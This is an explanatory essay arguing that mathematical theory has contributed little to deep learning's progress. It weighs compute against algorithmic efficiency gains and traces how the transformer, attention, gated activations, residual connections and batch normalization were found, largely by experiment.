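# How little mathematical theory has driven progress in deep learning

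## What counts as theory, and what would it mean for theory to drive progress?

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, including chatbots, image generators and programs that write code. It consists of training neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, on examples until their outputs become useful. Engineers have improved these networks enormously since about 2012, largely by making them bigger, trying out designs and keeping what worked. Over the same years, mathematicians, statisticians and physicists have tried to explain why the networks learn as well as they do. People have long disputed whether this research contributed much to the improvement, partly because they mean different things by "theory".

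### A network that reads digits

The usual teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, describes one whose input is the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel image. These values feed a layer of 16 units ("neurons"), which feeds a second layer of 16, which feeds ten outputs, one per digit. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds another number, called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output.

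The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The first layer has 784 × 16 weights and 16 biases, or 12,560 parameters. The second layer adds 272 and the output layer 170, for a total of 13,002. The designer chooses the architecture, or arrangement of layers, separately, before training starts. In this case he chose 16 neurons per layer because that many fitted well on the screen.

Training begins with random parameters and therefore with useless answers. To improve them, the engineer needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Suppose an image shows a 3, and the network outputs 0.6 for "3", 0.4 for "8" and 0 for everything else. The correct output was 1 for "3" and 0 elsewhere, so the squared error is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. Averaging such errors over all the training images gives the loss, a single number that depends on all 13,002 parameters at once. Gradient descent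 then lowers it in small steps. For each parameter the computer works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and moves the parameter the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. The computer then recalculates the slopes and adjusts the weights again, often many thousands of times. In practice, engineers estimate the slopes from a small random batch of images at each step. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. SGD and its successors are called optimizers. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of neurons in a layer are hyperparameters, settings that someone must choose before training.

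A low loss on the training images is weak evidence of skill, since the network might have memorized them. Engineers therefore keep some images back for testing. The standard digit collection has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the test digits come from a different set of 250 writers, according to LibreTexts' *Learning with gradient descent*. Generalization is how well a trained network does on such unseen data. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, the little network gets about 96% of new images right, a test error of 4%, and tinkering with the hidden layers raises that to about 98%. The designer had hoped that the first layer would pick out edges and the second would assemble them into loops and lines. When he looked at the trained weights, he found blurry, almost random patterns, and the network confidently classified an image of pure noise as a 5.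 So even in a network this small, trial and error improved the score although the designer was wrong about how the network worked.

A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than training examples. The digit network has 13,002 parameters and 60,000 training images, so it is not overparameterized, but widening both hidden layers to 100 neurons would make it so by raising the count to 89,610. Many successful networks have been overparameterized, and these were the hardest to explain with older statistical theory.

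### Three kinds of theory, and what lies outside them

Theory, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is a body of mathematical results about learning systems. Some of those results are proved guarantees: theorems with stated assumptions and a conclusion that holds in every case that meets them. Gradient descent has a well-known one, which Mark Schmidt sets out in a conference tutorial, ICML's *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026). To see it at work, strip the network down to a single weight *w* and let the loss be 50*w*², a bowl with its bottom at zero. The slope at any point is 100*w*, so the slope itself changes at a rate of 100. Call the largest such rate anywhere on the loss surface L. The theorem is that every step lowers the loss, until the slope reaches zero, as long as the learning rate stays below 2/L, here 0.02. Starting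 from *w* = 1 with a learning rate of 0.019, the weight moves to −0.9, then 0.81, then −0.729, and closes in on zero. At 0.021 it moves to −1.1, then 1.21, and flies off. The version for any number of parameters limits the loss after one step:

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηL/2) × ‖gradient‖²

Here η is the learning rate and the gradient is the list of all the slopes. The bracket is positive exactly when η is below 2/L, and the right-hand side is lowest when η equals 1/L.

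Engineers can't use this result directly for neural networks. The slopes of a network's loss surface can change arbitrarily fast, so L is infinite and no fixed learning rate is safe everywhere. Theorists can repair the argument by replacing L with the sharpness at the current point, which is finite and allows longer steps where the surface is flatter, but the safe learning rate then varies from point to point. Even in simpler problems where L is finite, the ICML tutorial reports that the textbook choice of 1/L works terribly in practice. The reason is that any guarantee has to cover the worst case. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, an analysis with minimal assumptions applies most widely, but its bounds are far from what people observe. Generalization bounds, the theorems that limit how far error on new data can exceed error on training data, are also guarantees.

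Calculations of typical behavior describe what happens on average rather than in the worst case. In the digit network before training, each first-layer neuron sums 784 products. If the weights are random with an average of zero, the positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum is typically about 28 times the size of one product (the square root of 784), not 784 times. To keep the sum near the size of one pixel value, the initial weights should have a typical size of about 1/28. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, trace this rule to a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and note that it follows easily from the central limit theorem, the result that sums of many independent random quantities follow a bell curve. The rule guarantees nothing about any one random draw, but it gives engineers a number they can use, and the approximation improves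 as the layers get wider. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin take the approach much further in a book, where they calculate that the predictions of wide networks follow nearly bell-shaped distributions and that the ratio of depth to width controls the departures from that shape. "Learning mechanics" is a 2026 name for a physics-like program built on such calculations.

Theory also includes mathematics borrowed from other fields. Stochastic differential equations, for example, describe quantities that drift and are also subject to random noise. Theorists have treated SGD as a step-by-step approximation to such an equation, in which the drift is toward lower loss and the noise comes from the random choice of batch. The equation predicts that training will follow nearly the same path if the batch size and learning rate are both doubled and the number of steps is halved. Borrowed mathematics can also supply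 the method itself, as well as describe training.

Empirical laws differ from all of these. Suppose an engineer trains the digit network with 16, 32, 64 and 128 neurons per layer, plots the test error, and extends a smooth curve through the four points to forecast the error at 256. The forecast may be excellent, but the engineer used no mathematics of learning to make it. The scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to its size, data and computation are curves of this type. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet predict their exponents reliably from first principles in realistic settings.

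The verdict on theory depends on whether scaling laws, one of the best-known successes credited to it, count as theory. Simon and colleagues list them among the ways in which theory has already begun to help practitioners. There is precedent for this, since Kepler's and Ohm's laws also began as regularities in measurements and both are considered part of physics. But if the question is whether mathematics spared engineers some experiments, scaling laws can hardly count as a contribution from mathematics, because they exist only as a result of experiments.

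### When theory has driven an advance

Mathematics related to any advance in deep learning is easy to find, so the claim that theory drove one needs a test. Theory drove an advance if the theoretical result came first, engineers used it to decide what to do, and they probably would not have found the same thing as soon by trial and error.

The timing condition separates theory that drives progress from theory that explains it afterward. For example, Simon and colleagues describe the theoretical work on the batch-size rule above as having clarified a useful rule of thumb for carrying over a learning rate from one batch size to another. *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, a 2026 post on Under the Assumptions, a theorist's blog, similarly distinguishes theory that guided or refined practice from theory that mostly organized what practitioners already knew. An explanation can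 be valuable in its own right, and if someone later uses it to derive a new instruction, it can earn credit for that instruction.

Requiring theory to give an instruction excludes results that are true and came early but don't guide practice. The 2/L theorem, for example, is older than deep learning, but it doesn't give someone about to train a large network a learning rate to try.

The counterfactual condition is the hardest to settle, because nobody can rerun history without the theorem. The argument over maximal update parameterization, or muP, illustrates this difficulty. muP is a rule for changing the training settings as a network gets wider so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same, which lets engineers tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. The LessWrong post *Quick paper review*, a mostly critical response to Simon and colleagues, treats such scaling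 rules as the notable exception to theory's lack of practical results, but withholds part of the credit because the rules can also be derived by experiment or from simple toy models. However, people who could have found a rule by trial might not have found it as soon, and toy models are themselves a modest kind of theory. Better evidence would be how long engineers had faced the problem and whether any of them found the rule independently. Within days, the same reviewer softened the verdict in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which grants that at least one theoretical tradition has made falsifiable predictions that practice confirmed.

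The test excludes everyday calculus and linear algebra. Deep learning would be impossible without them, since every layer of the digit network is a matrix multiplication and every training step needs derivatives. Schmidt traces gradient descent back to Cauchy in 1847. If this mathematics counted, theory would have driven every advance equally, and the test could not separate the advances that theory drove from those it didn't.

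### Alchemy and steam engines

The best-known public dispute over the role of theory took place in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won the Test of Time award for a decade-old paper on random features, a fast approximation to a class of methods that theorists understood well. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field was accumulating tricks that worked but that hardly anyone understood. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists made real discoveries, and also describes cryptography as alchemy before Claude Shannon, and later Diffie and Hellman, gave it mathematical foundations.

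Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that theorists left to themselves study simple things, and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He compared blaming engineers for the lag to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

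He also claimed that the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nothing guaranteed that training would converge. Their loss surfaces are non-convex, with many valleys instead of the single bowl in the one-weight example. According to him, researchers turned to methods with proofs, including random features, the subject of the paper that had just won Rahimi his prize. If LeCun is right, theory did influence practice in that period, but for the worse. However, he is not a neutral witness, since the neglect hurt his own work, and slow computers and small data sets probably explain some of it as well.

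Rahimi conceded more to LeCun than the reputation of their quarrel suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory", and added that math for math's sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems from which newcomers could learn what experts knew intuitively. He agreed that alchemical methods speed the field up, and both men accepted that practice had run ahead of theory.

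Other people draw a different lesson from the history LeCun cites. At CBMM's panel *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio recounted how, after Volta built his battery in 1800, inventors made telegraphs, generators and motors without knowing what electricity was. Maxwell's theory arrived some sixty years later, and Poggio credits it with opening the way to radio. LeCun lists radio as a device that preceded its theory, but he is referring to information theory, which came after radio, whereas Maxwell's theory came before it. Such precedents make it plausible that theory arrives late and then becomes productive, but they cannot show that deep learning has reached that stage.

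Lorenzo Rosasco, another member of the panel, recalled that about fifteen years earlier, mathematicians could analyze the methods in common use precisely enough to inform, to some extent, how people designed algorithms. But he said he was not sure whether deep learning theory was useful to deep learning.

By 2026 theorists were making the point more bluntly. Schmidt, who has spent much of his career proving convergence results, told his audience that a decade of impressive work on them had had little effect on practice. Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers who argue that a real theory is on its way, concede on their first page that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They attribute the training methods now in use largely to trial and error, and they call the training and use of large models "more alchemy than science" in a passage that cites Rahimi's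 talk. Their concession is better evidence than a skeptic's complaint would be, because they are arguing for the importance of their own subject.

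## What produced the gains of the deep learning era?

Deep learning systems have improved since 2012 broadly because developers trained them with far more compute and found methods that got better results from the same amount of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by analyzing hundreds of language models from the research literature. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023, training compute grew by a factor of about ten million, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions can be compared by their powers of ten, which are about 7 for compute and 4.3 for methods. By that measure, compute accounted for a little over 60% of the progress.

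The 22,000-fold estimate is the less certain of the two. Developers who adopted new methods were often also training larger models, so some of the gain attributed to the methods may have come from size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a correction by Parker Whitfill that would lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. The estimate also combines all the new methods, so it can't be used to tell which of them mattered. Gundlach's group, most of them at MIT, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments.

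### Taking a transformer apart

The group measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 30 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10, the gain is 3. A language model's loss is higher when the model assigns less probability to the words that actually come next.

The researchers ran ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, a small version of the 2017 architecture behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older alternative and measured how much more compute the network then needed.

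Most components contributed little. A newer version of the fixed curve inside each neuron gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. The three learning-rate schedules tested differed by less than 5%. The larger gains came from rescaling the network's internal values before each layer's main operation instead of after it (1.87), and from replacing SGD with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter separately (1.67).

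These gains overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times predicted from the individual measurements. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Testing parts one at a time therefore tends to exaggerate each one's contribution.

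With all the tested changes, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. The researchers took estimates from other papers for the changes they could not test: a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into chunks, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. These estimates brought the total to about 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

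### An advantage that grows with scale

Most of the missing factor, they concluded, appears only in larger models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on text from the web, tuned the learning rate separately for each type, and plotted the loss against the compute. Both sets of results lay close to a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

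Here C is compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improved faster as compute grew.

Setting the two losses equal shows that, to match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. The gain therefore grows about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one, and on the fitted curves it is about 77 at the compute developers were using in 2017. A transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same exponent as a modern one (0.089), so later refinements saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size. Replacing SGD with Adam hardly changed the exponent either.

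The researchers identified one other gain that depends on scale. A developer with a fixed budget must divide it between a bigger network and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for doing so, fitted to experimental results, and in 2022 the "Chinchilla" study replaced it with one that calls for more data. Gundlach's group calculated the gain from this change rather than measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla rule was correct and worked out how much compute developers would waste by following Kaplan's.

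Extending all the curves to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gave a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Power of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller components | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the gain, since (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53 is 0.88. This calculation uses the exponents of ten because the gains multiply. The total gain would still be about 1,300-fold without the smaller components, but less than 10-fold without the transformer.

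The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total of 3,360. The researchers suggest that better data, better text chunking, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could account for the difference.

Errors in the exponents could greatly change the total gain, because the largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ operations and the extrapolation goes about a hundred thousand times further. Narrowing or widening the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since the field spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. The estimates have also changed as the researchers revised the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, quotes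 a gain of about 91 for 2017, where the current text gives 77. The concentration of the gains is more certain than their total, because the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried.

A gain that grows with compute also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year and changes nothing else. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the steady algorithmic progress recorded in earlier studies came from growth in compute, which rose by a factor of about 4.1 a year for notable models and kept increasing the advantage of an existing architecture. Someone who kept training with 10¹⁶ operations may have seen only a 20-fold gain from algorithms,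 less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law implies for a single decade.

### Better data

Gundlach's group ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models using different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12 and better model recipes gave 3.7.

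The 2019 data set contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on far more of the web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. This is close to pure trial and error, because developers can train models on different selections of pages and keep the selection that gives the better model without knowing why a page helps.

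The 12-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the threefold allowance for data in the other study. Part of the difference probably comes from how performance was measured. Patel and Han scored test answers instead of text prediction, and careful filtering may favor text that helps with test questions. They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text.

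Patel and Han warn against treating 3.7 as the full value of research on models. As networks and computer clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Much research on models went into removing these obstacles, which let developers use more compute. Some of the ten-million-fold growth in compute therefore depended on better methods, and counting compute and algorithms separately overlooks this.

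### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same eight processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Each record comes with the code change that produced it, so the competition documents progress one idea at a time. In April 2026 a researcher at an AI evaluation group, with an AI coding assistant, sorted these changes by how non-obvious each idea was and where it came from.

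The shallowest changes included installing a newer version of a software library and lowering a cap on the network's output values from 30 to 15. Moderate changes, such as increasing the batch size in three phases, took some expertise to adapt. Shallow and moderate changes together produced a speedup of about 21-fold, and deeper changes multiplied that by about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. The deeper changes included Muon, a new optimizer that the developers of much larger models later adopted. Techniques that contestants imported directly from a paper or library contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total, techniques they adapted contributed 3.0, and techniques they invented for the competition contributed 1.6.

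The competition started well behind the best existing practice, and this favored borrowing known techniques over inventing new ones. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records contained one. The list of records also omits contestants' failed attempts, and some tricks that work at this size will fail in larger models.

The labels "shallow" and "deep" don't indicate whether a change came from theory. A non-obvious idea can come from tinkering. For one of the deep records, the inventor combined a technique from 2017 with ideas from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to store extra information about pairs of neighboring words. A shallow change may install software built on someone else's mathematics. "Imported" means only that the contestant found the technique elsewhere. Whoever published it may have derived it from a theorem or tried twenty variants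 and kept the best one.

The same limit applies to Gundlach and colleagues, who sort innovations by whether their benefit grows with scale. Neither project checked whether a theoretical result had led to any of the innovations. The speedrun does show that contestants could get most of a 31-fold improvement by tuning and combining known techniques, using timed runs to see whether each change had helped.

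### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for crediting scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton writes that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it eventually performs better.

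His main examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, but its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

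Sutton's examples are persuasive, although he chose them to make his point and gives no numbers. The measurements from Gundlach's group partly fit his argument, because the most valuable innovation the group found was an architecture whose advantage increases with compute. But the group also extrapolates that a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would have needed more than a thousand times as much compute to match a 2023 transformer, so cheaper computation would not have been enough without a method that could use it well.

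"The Bitter Lesson" argues against building in knowledge about chess, language or vision, and it does not discuss theorems about learning, though people sometimes cite it against theory. Sutton wants researchers to concentrate on search and learning, the two general methods that he thinks can absorb any amount of computation. A theorem that improved either method would fit his program. In the speech competition he describes, the winners used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a random process with unobserved states. They used more computation and more mathematics than the losers, who relied on expert knowledge of speech.

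### Newer evidence for algorithms

A more recent paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), gives algorithms a larger role. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, whereas a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, rates models on a common scale of capability, combines the ratings with data on training compute, and estimates how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. This includes gains in what a model can do that don't show up in its loss, but it is again a statistical estimate from historical models, with the same risk of confusing the effects of better methods with those of size.

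The strongest testimony comes from Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He helped found scaling laws with the 2020 rule, yet he gives most of the credit to something other than scale. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, well below what outsiders had assumed. The largest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread.

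Kaplan's data also show where some of the gains came from. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. All three had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly, among other things. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach's group looked only at pretraining and stopped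 at 2023, so their figure of 3,360 excludes these gains.

Pretraining may have sped up too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of capability showed no comparable acceleration. Developers rarely publish this kind of data, so outsiders have little evidence about the cause.

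Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his view of algorithms if researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also require compute. That would also help explain why the effects of compute and algorithms are so hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory may need a lot of compute to recognize its value.

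### Why better algorithms are not evidence of better theory

In estimates like these, "algorithms" covers almost any improvement that more compute does not explain, including a new architecture, a better filter for web pages, a new way of rewarding correct answers, or a better learning rate. Engineers can find any of these with or without a theorem. They might choose a learning rate, for example, by trying five. To credit theory, we would need to know how engineers arrived at each improvement, and compute-equivalent gains do not include that information.

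The Chinchilla correction is a gain whose origin is known. It replaced one empirical law with another and was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, without anyone deriving the right answer from first principles. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's group had gone wrong because they used small models, left out some of the parameters when counting a model's size, and raised the learning rate at the start of training over the same period for every model. The Chinchilla researchers counted all the parameters and ran new experiments.

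Compute-equivalent gains could also understate theory's contribution. Some components in the ablations save little compute but make training more stable, and a calculation that kept an expensive run from collapsing would barely count as an efficiency gain. It might have let a developer train a larger model, and the benefit would then appear in the statistics as more compute.

Still, even if theory had been responsible for all the smaller components and mixture-of-experts, it would have supplied a factor of only 2.6 out of the measured 3,360-fold efficiency gain up to 2023. Theory could have driven most of that gain only if it had led researchers to the transformer.

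## How were the standard components found, and did theory foresee them?

In 2017 a group working mostly at Google assembled the transformer from existing parts, including attention, residual connections, layer normalization and the Adam optimizer. No theorem led them to the design, and they defended it with scores on translation tests. The inventors of the parts usually explained why their methods worked, but several explanations later proved incomplete or wrong.

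### Attention and the transformer

Attention lets a network draw on other words while it processes one word. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant another word is, it multiplies the current word's query by the other word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. For three words, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the average comes mostly from the first word's value.

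An LSTM passes information along one word at a time, so a detail from early in the text has to survive every later step, and the computer can't work on all the words at once. With attention, any two words are one step apart, and during training the computer can process every position in parallel. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, made this case by counting operations and steps. The argument was sound about hardware and the distance between words, but no one could use it to predict how well the network would learn.

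The design does contain one small calculation of typical behavior, based on the same reasoning as the rule for initial weights in the digit network. If a query and a key each have 64 random entries of typical size 1, their score is typically about 8, the square root of 64. Scores that large would give one word nearly all the weight and leave almost no slope to learn from, so the designers divided every score by 8.

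The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. He credits this argument to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who has been writing an essay about it. Before 2017, many researchers had recognized attention as a way to parallelize training and carry information across long texts. On this account, they did not need a new theorem to invent the transformer. Patel adds that deep learning has not needed much new theory in the past fifteen years.

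Two years may be a slight overestimate. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017, and the paper on residual connections, which the transformer depends on, appeared only in December 2015, though related shortcut designs existed by the middle of that year. Hindsight also makes any combination of known parts look obvious. Still, if Douglas is even roughly right, a theory that could rank architectures before anyone trained them would have given the field its most valuable innovation a year or more earlier.

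Explanations came later and are still partial. Four years after the transformer was invented, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed versions with at most two layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They found "induction heads", attention units that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. These can explain how small models pick up patterns from their input text, and they form only in models with at least two attention layers. In October 2026, a Quanta Magazine columnist was still asking why attention is the key, in *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?*

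### Gated activations

After attention, each transformer layer passes every word's numbers through a small ordinary network. In the 2017 version, each neuron computed a weighted sum and replaced negative results with zero, a curve known as ReLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried something else. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, had each neuron compute two weighted sums, *a* and *b*, pass only *a* through a curve, and multiply the results. In the variant called SwiGLU, the output is

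*a* × σ(*a*) × *b*

where σ is the S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5, the output is about 0.88. If *b* is 0, the output is 0 whatever *a* is, so one sum acts as a gate on the other.

Gated neurons need three tables of weights instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights equal. He trained eight versions of the same model to fill in missing stretches of text. The ReLU version finished with a loss of 1.677, and two ungated versions with different curves did no better, at 1.679 and 1.683. All five gated versions had lower losses, with SwiGLU at 1.636 and the best at 1.633. Even the gated version with no curve at all reached 1.648. Repeated short runs of the same version typically differed by less than 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the gated versions' lower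 losses.

Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2016, and Noam Shazeer later tried variants of them in the Transformer's feed-forward layers. His only explanation for why they worked was that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". According to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), SwiGLU became the most widely used variant in recent language models.

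*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a broader retest that Shazeer coauthored, confirmed the gain. The plain transformer reached a loss of 1.865, and the best of Shazeer's variants reached 1.807. The retest also included SELU, a curve with much stronger theoretical support. Günter Klambauer and colleagues had derived it in 2017 from a fixed-point theorem, which shows that signals passing through many layers will settle near an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With SELU, the transformer's loss was 1.967, worse than the plain version's. The comparison is a little unfair, because Klambauer and colleagues meant SELU for networks without normalization layers, and transformers have them. But the theorem concerned the stability of signals, which was not what limited a transformer's loss.

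### Residual connections

By 2015, engineers had found that adding layers beyond a certain depth made image-recognition networks worse, though they had expected it to help. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks of 20 and 56 layers trained on small photographs. The deeper one made more errors even on its training images, so it was failing to learn them rather than memorizing them at the expense of new ones.

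This was puzzling, because a deep network can always match a shallow one. If 20 of its layers are copied from the trained shallow network and the other 36 pass their input along unchanged, the error is the same. So good settings for the 56-layer network existed, but gradient descent did not find them. Mathematical results about what a network *can* represent were correct but did not help, because the difficulty was in finding the settings.

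The researchers, then at Microsoft, made passing the input along the default. Instead of having a group of layers compute an output from scratch, they had it compute a change F(*x*) and added the input back:

output = *x* + F(*x*)

To do nothing, the layers now only had to make F zero. The added connection has no parameters and costs almost no computation. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled training photographs, it reversed the effect of depth on the error rate:

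| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The team went on to train networks with 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet competition.

Their reasoning was modestly mathematical. They cited multigrid methods, which solve differential equations faster by working with corrections to a rough solution, as a sign that restating a problem can make it easier. To check their idea, they measured F in trained networks and found that it was generally small. But they could not say why plain deep networks had failed. The usual explanation was vanishing gradients, slopes that shrink toward zero on their way back through many layers, and He and colleagues ruled it out because the slopes in their plain networks were a normal size. They conjectured that such networks learn exponentially slowly and left the reason to future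 study.

Elhage and colleagues later described the same connections in transformers as a communication channel that all the layers share. Researchers had introduced the connections in 2015 without needing this account of how a trained model moves information.

### Batch normalization and the explanation that failed

The slopes in those plain networks were healthy because the team had used batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. This method takes each neuron's values across a batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then rescales and shifts the result by two amounts that the network learns. Transformers use similar methods that normalize over the numbers for a single word instead of over a batch.

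Whenever training changes an early layer, the later layers receive inputs with a different distribution and have to adjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and proposed that batch normalization would speed up training by reducing it. Training did speed up, and their explanation became the standard one. In his 2017 "alchemy" speech, Rahimi complained that the field was repeating the explanation without a theorem or an experiment to support it.

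Five months later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) supplied the experiment in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. They trained an image network with batch normalization, then added random noise to the normalized values, changing the noise's average and spread at every training step. Each layer's inputs then shifted constantly, even more than in a network without normalization. If batch normalization helped by reducing this shift, the benefit should have disappeared. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the one without noise and much better than the one without normalization.

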